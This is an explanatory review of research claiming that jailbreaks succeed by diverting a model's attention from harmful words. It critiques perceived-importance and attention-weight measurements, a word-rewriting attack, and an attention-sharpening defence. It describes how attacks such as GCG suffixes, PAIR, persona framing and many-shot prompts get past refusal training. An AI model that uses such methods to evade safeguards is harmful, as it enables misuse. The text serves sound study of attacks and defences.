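# Adversarial prompts that divert a language model from the harmful intent of a request, and whether they transfer between models

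## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes it in a glossary of attacks on machine learning as a user's attempt to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, including refusal. The harmful request itself may be a single short sentence, which the attacker surrounds with text that gets the model to answer.

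Why it works is less settled. One explanation is that the surrounding text draws the model's focus away from the words that reveal the harm. Some researchers add that the diversion is specific to the model the attacker used to develop it, which would explain why many jailbreaks fail on other models. Judging this explanation requires knowing roughly what a chat model computes between receiving a request and producing the first word of its reply.

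### From request to reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The chat software puts the developer's instructions before the user's message and adds fixed markers, called chat-template tokens, that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The last of these tokens matters here because the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at that position.

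Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chat models. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

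$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) bases its experiments on this fact. Any information about the request at the last template token must have arrived through attention, so attention is the obvious place to look for a diversion.

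Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. A head computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ compares its query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

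Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The function that turns the scores into weights is called softmax. Its exponentials make every weight positive, and its denominator makes the weights sum to 1.

In a hypothetical example, the request "pick a lock" is three tokens, and a later position attends only to those three. The scores inside the exponentials are 1 for "pick", 0 for "a" and 2 for "lock". The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the first row below. The other rows show what happens when text is added after the request and the three original scores stay the same.

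| Prompt | "pick" | "a" | "lock" | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | none |
| Plus one token with score 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Plus twenty tokens with score 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Twenty added tokens as bland as "a" together take almost two thirds of the attention weight. Harmless text such as a shopping list can therefore reduce the weight on a harmful request, so a drop in that weight is not by itself evidence of an adversarial effect. A fair test has to compare the attack with harmless text of the same length. The calculation is exact only if the attention scores stay the same. From the second layer on, the added text also changes the query at the position attending to the request, so the request's share of attention in a given head can fall by more or less than calculated, or occasionally rise.

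### Refusal training

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text. After this stage it continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They train it on examples of good refusals or use people's preferences between pairs of replies. They can use these preferences to train a reward model for reinforcement learning or to adjust the language model directly.

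The aim of this training has recently shifted. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method used for OpenAI's GPT-5 that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards any help the model can still give safely. The method focuses less on whether the user's intent is bad and more on whether the answer is safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) surveys work that also moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The explanation that jailbreaks work because models fail to recognise harmful intent fits the older kind of training best, and most experiments on it used models trained that way. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), methods for training models to resist malicious attacks kept improving during 2025, so an attack's success rate on a 2023 model is a poor guide to its success rate on a current one.

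### The claim

Lin, Li and colleagues presented *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. The paper gives the fullest version of the explanation, which has three parts.

1. A refusal-trained model focuses on the words that reveal harmful intent. In a request for help to build a bomb, "build" and "bomb" count for more than "to" and "a". The same model before safety training shows no such preference.
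2. The attacker's added text creates what Lin and colleagues call a high-importance region, which draws the model's focus away from those words. The model then fails to recognise the intent, and answers.
3. The search that produced the added text has overfitted it to one model's parameters, and even to the order of its own tokens. On another model the diversion weakens, the focus returns to the harmful words, and the model refuses.

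The source model is the one on which the attacker developed the attack, and a target model is another model on which someone then tries it. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transfer to include targets that differ from the source in architecture or training data. A universal attack works with many different harmful requests on the same model, but it may still fail on every other model.

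The parts of the claim can be true or false separately, since the first two concern what happens inside one model and the third concerns pairs of models. A diversion could be real and still carry over to any model that represents text in a similar way. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) explains transfer by how strong an attack is on its source model and how similar the two models' internal representations are. Attacks also don't always fail to transfer. The researchers who introduced automated suffixes in 2023 reported that theirs worked on several commercial chatbots. Lin and colleagues list a full theory of transfer as an open question.

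### The families of attack

The attacks that researchers use to test the claim differ in what they do to the harmful request.

- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leaves the request intact and appends an adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search has found and that a human reader usually cannot make sense of.
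- **PAIR** (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to reword the request and surround it with readable text.
- **DAN** ("Do Anything Now") stands for persona framing, in which the prompt asks the model to play a character who has no restrictions.
- **Many examples in context** is an attack that places a long run of made-up exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, ahead of the real request.
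- **CodeAttack** disguises the request as a programming task.

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) sorts attacks by where they add text: after the request (GCG), before it (many examples) or on both sides (PAIR). GCG keeps the request and the added text separate, so an experimenter can measure or block either one, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from GCG. PAIR may change the words that reveal the harmful intent, and disguising the request in code may leave no plain statement of that intent for the model to be diverted from. The claim could therefore hold for suffixes like GCG's without holding for these other attacks.

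### Registering harm, refusing, and transferring

Lin and colleagues connect whether a model recognizes that a request is harmful, whether it refuses, and whether an attack that defeats it also defeats another model. In their account, the text added to the request hides its intent, so the model does not refuse. But a model could also fully recognize the harm and answer anyway, if the added text acts on a later step between recognition and refusal. The user cannot tell these cases apart because both produce a harmful answer.

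An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works, so measuring it requires a way to judge whether each attack worked. The simplest method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Lin and colleagues use this as their basic measure, alongside stricter ones that rely on a second model. Arditi and colleagues point out that phrase matching does not check whether the reply is coherent or contains anything harmful.

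To separate recognition from refusal, researchers look at the activations, and their usual tool is a direction. They run a model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the activation at one layer and one position, and subtract the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The result is a vector that points from the typical harmless activation towards the typical harmful one. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's activation lies along this vector, and they can add it to the activations or remove it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using activations at the template tokens that follow the user's text. They call it a refusal direction because adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses.

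The method picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets. In a refusal-trained model, the harmful prompts are nearly always the ones the model refuses, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes a judgement of harm with a tendency to refuse. Distinguishing a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction requires prompts where harm and refusal do not coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

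### What "attention" means

In everyday speech, attention means noticing, and most readers will assume this sense when they read that a jailbreak "distracts" a model. No experiment measures noticing directly. Researchers measure one of three other things and often use the same vocabulary for all of them. For example, Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both write about a model's "focus" on the harmful part of a prompt, but they use the word for quantities calculated in quite different ways.

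Hu and colleagues define focus as attention weight. They sum the weights from the last input position to the tokens of the harmful request, and compare the total with and without the attack.

A large weight need not mean a large effect, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector and that vector may be tiny. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) sets out the problem. In the lock example, let each value be a single number: 2 for "pick", 1 for "a" and 0.1 for "lock". The head's output is then 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.07, or about 0.65, and "lock", which has two thirds of the weight, supplies a tenth of it. With real vectors the directions count as well, since a value that points against the output subtracts from it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of position $j$ as

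$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

where $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the head's final linear step and $o_i$ is the output. Contributions sum to 1, as weights do, but a single contribution can be negative. The dominance score of Ben-Tov and colleagues is the same idea for a whole stretch of text: the share of an attention layer's output at the last template token that comes from, say, the suffix.

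The difference is large in practice. Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several measures in four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, blanked out the tokens at the top or bottom of each ranking, and recorded how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to which tokens mattered. The first token of a text often receives a lot of weight but contributes very little, so they left such tokens out of the main comparison to keep the result from depending on them. They tested on ordinary web text and school mathematics, so the result is a general warning about attention weights rather than a finding about jailbreaks.

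Another limit of both weights and contributions is that they can attribute information about the request to the suffix. The suffix comes after the request, so its positions can take in information about the request in an early layer. When the last template token draws on those positions a layer or two later, it may receive some of that information too.

Deleting words avoids that bookkeeping. Lin and colleagues define the focus on a word as its perceived importance, which is how much the model's prediction about the prompt's intent changes when they remove the word. This measure includes the word's effects through the whole model, even indirect ones, but it doesn't show where in the model the change arises, and it doesn't use attention weights.

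## Removing words one at a time: the original measurement

Lin and colleagues measure perceived importance by appending the unfinished sentence "This intent is" to the prompt and recording the model's prediction for the next word. They then delete one word of the prompt, run the model again with the same ending, and record how much the prediction changes. They do this for each word in turn.

The prediction takes the form of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits after prompt $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same prompt without word $i$, then the perceived importance of word $i$ is

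$$I_i = d\big(z(x),\, z(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $d$ is the size of the difference between the two lists. Lin and colleagues give no formula for $d$ when they describe the measurement. They report the results as shares that add up to 100%, and they probably use softmax for this conversion too, because they mention leaving it out of a later calculation.

The general technique is called leave-one-out attribution, and it is still in use. It needs a separate run of the model for every token, so Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, look for ways to approximate it on long prompts. A five-word request needs only a few runs, so the direct method takes little compute.

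### The worked example

Lin and colleagues apply the method to the request "how to build a bomb", using a 19-token GCG suffix as the attack. The source model is Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the target is Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family. They also measure Llama-2-7B, the version without chat or safety training. They report that the 7B chat model answers the request with the suffix attached, while the 13B chat model refuses it. The table gives the shares in per cent.

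| Model and prompt | how | to | build | a | bomb | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B without safety training, request alone | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 22 | none |
| 7B chat, request alone | 16 | 14 | 21 | 12 | 37 | none |
| 13B chat, request alone | 16 | 13 | 31 | 13 | 27 | none |
| 7B chat, with suffix | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 63 |
| 13B chat, with suffix | 14 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 35 |
| 7B chat, suffix halves swapped | 11 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 40 |

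In the 7B chat model, "build" and "bomb" together account for 58% of the importance when the request stands alone. When the suffix is added, their share falls to 15% and the suffix accounts for 63%. In the 13B model, the suffix accounts for only 35%. Lin and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the suffix diverts the source model from the harmful intent, while the target model refocuses on it.

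Even on the plain request, "bomb" matters most in the smaller of the two chat models and "build" matters most in the larger one, and each word's share changes by 10 points between them. The suffix's drop from 63% to 35% is much larger, but the comparison uses only one request and one suffix.

### How much of this is length

The suffix's 63% is less than the 79% it would get if the total were split evenly over all 24 tokens. Its 19 tokens average about 3.3% each, while each word of the request still has 7% or 8%.

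Suppose that each of the suffix's 19 tokens mattered exactly as much as "a" did in the plain request, which was 12% of the original total, and that the importance of the five original words stayed the same. The suffix would add 19 × 0.12 = 2.28 to a total of 1, so its share would be 2.28 / 3.28, or 70%, which is more than the real suffix holds. The result is the same whether the shares come from softmax or simple division.

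Length does not explain everything, because in this calculation "bomb" would still hold 11% and "a" only 4%, whereas in the real measurement both hold 7%. Something about the suffix removed the difference between the revealing words and the neutral ones. This is more interesting than the 63%, and it is the part of the example that best supports a diversion.

All of this assumes that Lin and colleagues deleted the suffix tokens one at a time and added up the results. They describe removing tokens individually, which suggests they did, but the published figure shows a single number for the whole suffix. If they deleted the suffix as one block, they scored only six items. An even split would give each about 17%, and the suffix's 63% is almost four times that, so the suffix would look like a real region of high importance. But deleting 19 tokens at once changes a prompt much more than deleting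 "a" does, and any 19 tokens might score highly. As with attention weights, the fair comparison is with other text of the same length.

Their second example, a PAIR attack, has the same problem on a larger scale. The request becomes "Creating a bomb", and the 130 tokens around it account for 67% of the importance in the 7B model, or about half a per cent per token, compared with 10% to 12% for each word of the request. When the surrounding text is scored as two blocks, the one after the request gets 54% and the one before it gets 13%, only slightly more than the word "a" in the request.

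Tests of other importance measures give another reason to be careful with long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a password in a long irrelevant text and asked models for it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question could matter to the answer. On Llama-2-7B, the best existing method gave those parts 21% of the total importance with 1,000 tokens of context and 7% with 4,000. The rest went to irrelevant text, especially punctuation and common words such as "the". The researchers did not test plain single-word deletion, and their prompts were far longer than a request with a GCG suffix. Still, many importance measures give added text a large share even when it has no effect.

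### Does the larger model refocus?

The shares always add up to 100%, so when the suffix's share falls from 63% in the 7B model to 35% in the 13B model, the other words' shares rise by a total of 28 points. "How" gains the most, at 7 points, followed by "build" with 6 and "bomb", "to" and "a" with 5 each. The neutral words "how", "to" and "a" therefore account for 17 of the 28 points.

As Lin and colleagues point out, the revealing words hold about twice as much importance in the 13B model as in the 7B model, but so do the neutral words. If the 13B model split the remaining 65% in the same proportions as on the plain request, "build" would get about 20%, "bomb" about 18% and the other words between 8% and 10% each. The measured shares for "build" and "bomb" are 14% and 12%, no higher than those for "how" and "to". In the PAIR example, "a" has a larger share in the 13B model (21%) than either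 "Creating" or "bomb" (18% each).

With the suffix attached, the revealing words lose their lead over the neutral words in both models, yet one model answers and the other refuses. Losing that lead therefore can't be enough to produce an answer, which is a serious problem for the explanation.

The revealing words "build" and "bomb" together have a 15% share in the model that answers and a 26% share in the one that refuses. This is consistent with the claim, since a model may refuse once the absolute share of such words is high enough. But the share of "bomb" rises whenever the suffix's share falls, just as the share of "a" does, so the rise isn't evidence that the model has found the harmful part of the prompt again. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure the shares for many prompts, some answered and some refused, and check whether the revealing words' share predicts refusal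 better than the suffix's share does.

### Swapping the halves of the suffix

Lin and colleagues use the term "distributional dependency" for the overfitting they see in jailbreaks, where the high-importance region depends on the source model's parameters and on the order of the input. They argue that a long suffix works through the interaction of its tokens, and that the search tunes this interaction to one model.

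To test this, they cut the GCG suffix into two equal parts, swapped them, and measured perceived importance again on the same 7B model. The suffix's share fell from 63% to 40%. Swapping the text before and after the request in the PAIR prompt lowered that text's share from 67% to 49%. They report that the model refuses the swapped GCG prompt but give no success rate for swapped prompts.

The test shows that token order affects the measurement, but it shows much less about parameters, because the model stayed the same throughout. Order also matters in ordinary language. Any competent model distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but that doesn't make either sentence overfitted. A suffix could depend heavily on token order and still work on many models, or it could still work after reordering on one model but fail on every other.

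The swapped suffix also raises the same problem for the refocusing explanation. The importance of "build" and "bomb" rises to 12% each, but that of "to" rises to 15%. Lin and colleagues report that the model now refuses, yet importance is spread as evenly over the request as when it answered.

To measure dependence on the model more directly, they computed each token's importance on the source and target models, without softmax, and summed the absolute differences over all tokens. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the total was about 12,900 for GCG, 9,300 for PAIR, and 1,900 for their own attack, which mostly replaces words within the request. They take the lower total as evidence that their attack depends less on a particular model.

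But a sum over tokens grows with the number of tokens. If a request has 12 tokens, a GCG suffix of 19 makes the prompt 2.6 times as long, which would explain a good part of the sevenfold gap between GCG and the rewriting attack, but not all of it. PAIR prompts are much longer than GCG prompts in the worked examples but have a lower total, so GCG's importance scores probably do vary more per token between models. An average per token would have settled this.

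Apart from that total, Lin and colleagues report no perceived-importance results across many prompts. They give no average shares for revealing and neutral words, and no comparison with random or harmless suffixes. They tried three wordings of the unfinished sentence, but only to see whether their attack still worked. It succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with each wording, though the answers were slightly less harmful with longer wordings. These tests don't show whether "bomb" would still account for 37% of the perceived importance if the sentence were phrased differently.

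### What the prediction measures

The unfinished sentence mentions intent, but the model may continue it with a word like "clear" or "to", which doesn't judge the request as "malicious" would. Perceived importance includes any change in the logits, so a deletion that made "obvious" more likely and "clear" less likely would count just as much as one that replaced "malicious" with "harmless". Lin and colleagues do not report which words their models predicted.

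The usual form of leave-one-out attribution avoids part of this problem by naming the output in advance. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the importance of a piece of context $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the full context and $R$ is a particular response. A positive value means that the piece made that response more likely. With "malicious" as $R$, the formula would measure how much each word of a request contributes to a judgement of malice. Another safeguard appears in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), which applies deletion to the words a model writes while reasoning. There a deletion counts only if it changes the model's most likely next word and the change involves the word the model actually wrote. This excludes shifts in probability among unrelated words.

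The prediction may also reflect refusal. Lin and colleagues note that in a chat model the blank falls where the model generates its first token. If the chat-template tokens come after the appended sentence, that token begins the reply, and for a harmful request it is likely to begin a refusal. Deleting "bomb" leaves "how to build a", which gives the model nothing to refuse, so the logits would change a great deal. The measurement would then identify the words that the refusal depends on. Lin and colleagues do not say whether they used the template tokens. If they did, the drop for "bomb" under attack would partly reflect the model no longer refusing, and could not show that the model had first failed to recognise the intent.

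The paper does not check the measure against requests whose intent is known. Such a check would have the model complete the sentence for each request and count how often the completion is right. The most useful cases would be harmful requests that the model answers. If the model still named the harm in its completion, it would have recognized the harm despite the attack.

Deleting one word at a time also works poorly when a prompt repeats itself. If two parts of a prompt reveal its purpose, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this as a known failure of measures that remove one item at a time, and tests them on prompts with deliberately repeated content. PAIR's added text is readable and written around a particular request. Where that text describes the harmful goal again, "bomb"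 would get a low score even if the model had interpreted the prompt correctly, because deleting the word from the request would leave plenty of other evidence of the goal. This is less likely with GCG, whose suffix in the example has no obvious connection to bombs.

It is also uncertain whether refusal depends on a few revealing words at all. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched inside a Llama model and a Gemma 2 model for the token positions that best explain why a jailbreak succeeded. In the early layers, these were mostly in the user's text, with no strong preference for words over punctuation marks. That comparison does not separate words like "bomb" from words like "how", so revealing words could still matter most. But punctuation reveals no intent by itself, so its role suggests that refusal draws on information the model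 has already spread across the sentence.

### The model without safety training

In the 7B model without safety training, every word of the request scores between 19% and 22%. Lin and colleagues infer that this model understands the sentence's meaning but cannot recognize the intent behind it, and that safety training teaches a model to do so.

The even shares are weak evidence for that. If they come from softmax, they depend on the size of the logit changes as well as on their proportions. In a hypothetical three-word prompt, softmax would turn importances of 1, 2 and 3 into shares of 9%, 24% and 67%, but importances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 into 30%, 33% and 37%. A model whose predictions after "This intent is" change only slightly would therefore show nearly equal shares even if removing "bomb" changed the predictions three times as much as removing "how".

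More direct evidence, however, makes it hard to maintain that a model without safety training has no information about harm. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to distinguish malicious prompts from normal ones. The classifiers were almost always correct from the early layers onwards, and they did about as well on models without safety training as on models with it. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar separation in four Qwen3 models before alignment training. Still, a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, and it may be detecting differences in topic and vocabulary rather than harm.

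The extra weight on "build" and "bomb" appears in the chat model but not in the base model, so it probably comes from the training in between. That training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so learning to refuse is not the only possible cause. A model that has learned to refuse will also react strongly to the loss of "bomb" even if it recognizes harm no better than before. The change therefore fits a model that uses its existing knowledge in a new way at least as well as it fits one that has gained a new ability.

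### The rewriting attack

Lin and colleagues also built an attack based on their explanation, called Perceived-importance Flatten, or PiF. It replaces neutral words in the request with words of similar meaning, so that importance spreads more evenly and the revealing words stand out less. In principle, this tests the explanation better than a suffix does, because the prompt stays about the same length and dilution can't explain the result. If spreading the importance more evenly makes a model answer, that is some evidence that the distribution of importance matters.

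The rewriting changed more than the importance of individual words. The published examples also add text that encourages the model to comply, and in one of them the rewriting garbles a word that revealed the harm. The attack can also try several versions on the target model and succeeds once the model answers, so the successful prompts need not be those with the most even importance. Separating the effect of evening out importance from the effects of these other changes would require a comparison with equally extensive rewrites that don't even it out.

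BERT's success at designing the rewrites is also in tension with Lin and colleagues' account of safety training. They usually design the rewrites with BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in blanks and has never learned to refuse anything. By their reasoning, such a model should not be able to discern harmful intent, yet rewrites designed on BERT worked slightly better than those designed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attribute this to BERT's architecture being better suited to judging individual words. But in their own illustration, BERT's three least important words in the bomb request are "to", "a" and "build", even though "build" is one of the two words that are supposed to reveal the intent.

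The attack's reported success rates are close to 100% on most target models, but they were measured by checking responses for refusal phrases. That method can greatly overstate success when an attacker has several attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reached an apparent 100% by repeatedly sending unchanged harmful requests, but the rate was 50% when a language model judged success. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) retested the rewriting attack with no queries to the target and used a classifier to judge harm. The average success rate ranged from zero on fine-tuned Llama models to about 25% on the most vulnerable family.

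## Measuring attention weights during attacks

Hu and colleagues looked at the attention weights directly, rather than deleting words as Lin and colleagues did. In July 2025 they reported that several kinds of jailbreak reduce the weight on the harmful request, an effect they call attention slipping. They think this effect is why the jailbreaks work, and they built a defence to counter it.

### The attention rate

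For each attention head, Hu and colleagues take the total weight $p$ on the harmful request, as seen from the last input position, and calculate a ratio:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{with attack text}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

A rate of 1 means the request has kept all its weight, and a rate of 0.3 means it has lost 70%.

The main experiment used 100 requests from AdvBench and four open chat models: Mistral-7B v0.2, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. The GCG search ran for 2,000 steps with a 60-token suffix, and the rate was calculated for every head in every layer at the start and end. On Gemma2-9B the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The rate also fell on the other three models, but the paper gives medians only for Gemma.

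The starting value of 0.8 serves as a control for length, because the suffix already has its full 60 tokens at that point but the search has not yet tuned them. The untuned tokens reduced the request's weight by about a fifth, and the rest of the fall to 0.3 came during the search. Attributing the whole 70% drop to the attack would ignore this effect of length. Compared with the control, the request keeps a little under 40% of its weight (0.3 / 0.8), though this is approximate because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the individual ratios.

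However, the control covers only one kind of text. A GCG search usually starts from a row of identical symbols, which may receive less attention than 60 tokens of ordinary prose. If a harmless paragraph about gardening also lowered the rate to 0.5, less of the drop would be due to the prompt being adversarial.

The softmax formula also limits what the rate can show. If the attention scores of the original tokens stay the same, the added text reduces all their weights by the same proportion, and

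$$\text{attention rate} = 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the share of the weight that goes to the added text. A rate of 0.8 then means that the suffix has 20% of the weight, and a rate of 0.3 means that it has 70%. But the developer's instructions and the chat-template tokens would have lost the same proportion as the harmful request. The fall could simply reflect a suffix that attracts a lot of attention, with no special effect on harmful words. Checking this would require the same ratio for other parts of the original prompt. It would also help to separate revealing words from neutral ones, since the rate adds up the whole request and can't show whether "bomb" lost more weight than "how".

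The median also treats all heads alike. A head whose weight on the request fell from 0.002 to 0.0006 counts as much as one whose weight fell from 0.5 to 0.15. This could hide the heads that matter, because *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that attacks suppress some heads' contribution to refusal while others stay active.

A more serious problem appears in an appendix to the attention-slipping paper. When Hu and colleagues reran GCG with nearly the same settings, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B resisted most of the attacks without any added defence. The success rate was 11% on Llama, compared with 63% on Qwen. The attack therefore usually fails on Gemma2-9B, the model whose attention was reported to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Hu and colleagues don't say whether that measurement included only successful prompts. If it didn't, a large loss of attention is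 not enough to produce a jailbreak.

### Masking the attack text

Attacks that use readable text often lack the natural starting point that GCG has, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished prompts. They replaced a randomly chosen part of the attack text (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none) with a placeholder and left the harmful request intact. They did this for GCG, for an attack that places eight made-up exchanges before the request, and for AutoDAN, which searches for readable text to put around the request. A trained classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

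With all three attacks, success rose and the attention rate fell as more of the original text replaced the placeholders. Prompt length can't easily explain this, because the placeholders kept it roughly constant. The result also extends the finding beyond unreadable suffixes.

The masking experiment does not establish that losing attention to the request causes attacks to succeed. If the attack text tells the model to play a character with no restrictions, masking half of the text removes half of those instructions and also replaces meaningful text with placeholders that draw less attention. Success and the attention rate would change together even if attention to the request had no effect on refusal. A better comparison would add harmless text that draws just as much attention away from the request. If the model still refused, the loss of attention could not be the cause. Another option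 would be to compare prompts at the same masking level and see whether those with lower attention rates succeed more often.

Two existing defences showed a similar pattern. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Strengthening either defence lowered the attack's success rate and raised the attention rate. But both defences interfere with the attack text, much as masking does, so these results have the same weakness as the masking results.

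### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues then tried to reverse the slipping directly. Their defence, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores for the prompt by a temperature $T$ below 1 before softmax turns them into weights. This widens the gaps between scores, so weight shifts from low-scoring tokens to high-scoring ones, while the total weight on the prompt stays the same.

Sharpening can increase or decrease the request's share of attention, depending on the scores of the tokens competing with it. In the "pick a lock" example, whose words have scores of 1, 0 and 2, a single added token with a score of 3 takes as much attention from the request as twenty tokens with a score of 0. Sharpening reduces the request's share in the prompt with the single token and increases it in the prompt with the twenty tokens.

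| Added text | Request's share, ordinary attention | Request's share, $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty tokens with score 0 | 36% | 76% |
| One token with score 3 | 36% | 14% |

Sharpening restores attention to the request in the first prompt, where many bland tokens had drawn it away, but reduces it further in the second, where the attention had gone to one token with a very high score.

They tested the defence on prompts that had already succeeded, taken from four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and the made-up exchanges). To measure how much the defence reduced quality, they had GPT-4 compare the defended models' replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the defended model won. The table gives averages over the four models.

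| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2 |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7 |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1 |

Sharpening halved the attack success rate and lowered the win rate by about 2.4 points, but the attack success rate with sharpening ranged from 28% on Gemma to 75% on Mistral. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures on average. But sharpening needs no extra computation, whereas Token Highlighter has to calculate gradients and SmoothLLM runs the model 20 times.

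The first row shows 100% because every prompt had already worked on the undefended model, so almost any disturbance to that model could only lower the rate. Searching for prompts against the defended model is a harder test. With GCG as the search method, average success was 42% without the defence, 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$. The weaker models benefited most, with Qwen's rate falling from 63% to 11% and Llama's only from 11% to 9%. The defence seems to make GCG less effective, but lower temperatures also made ordinary replies worse.

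That still doesn't show that sharpening works by restoring attention to the harmful request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it could stop an attack in two ways. Attention might concentrate on the request, so that the model detects the harm and refuses, or on the attack text, so that the model misses the malicious intent and writes something of no use to the attacker. They call the replies in the second case "on-topic harmful responses", presumably a mistake for off-topic and harmless ones, since a harmful answer would not stop the attack.

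This second possibility is a problem for the diversion explanation, which says that a model gives a harmful answer because it misses the harmful intent. Here, missing the intent makes the attack fail. The success rate can't separate the two possibilities, because it counts any failed attack as a success for the defence, whether the model refused or gave an irrelevant or garbled reply. Counting refusals separately from those replies would help, as would measuring the attention rate with sharpening switched on. The published results include neither measurement.

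### Comparing attention between prompts

The idea that attention explains jailbreaks predates the attention rate. *Feint and Attack*, which first appeared in October 2024 and was on the programme of the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, used the distribution of attention weights to design both an attack and a defence. Its evidence that attention matters is how well the two worked. But an attack designed to shift attention also changes the wording of the prompt, so its success could come from the new wording.

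Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared whole attention maps. An attention map records the weight that every position in a prompt gives to every other position. They averaged the maps over all heads and prompts in each layer, once for benign prompts and once for jailbreak prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\Delta A^{(l)} = \bar{A}^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}} - \bar{A}^{(l)}_{\text{benign}}$$

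In three instruction-tuned models, the differences were confined to particular parts of the attention map. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret this as a targeted rerouting of attention towards certain instruction tokens. They present the comparison as qualitative and point out that attention weights have no meaning by themselves.

The maps are a poor test of whether attention shifts away from the harmful words. They average attention by token position, and the fifteenth token might be "bomb" in one prompt and "the" in another. The benign and jailbreak prompts also differ in topic and style, so some of the differences between their maps might appear between any two collections of text. Hu and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the same harmful request with and without attack text.

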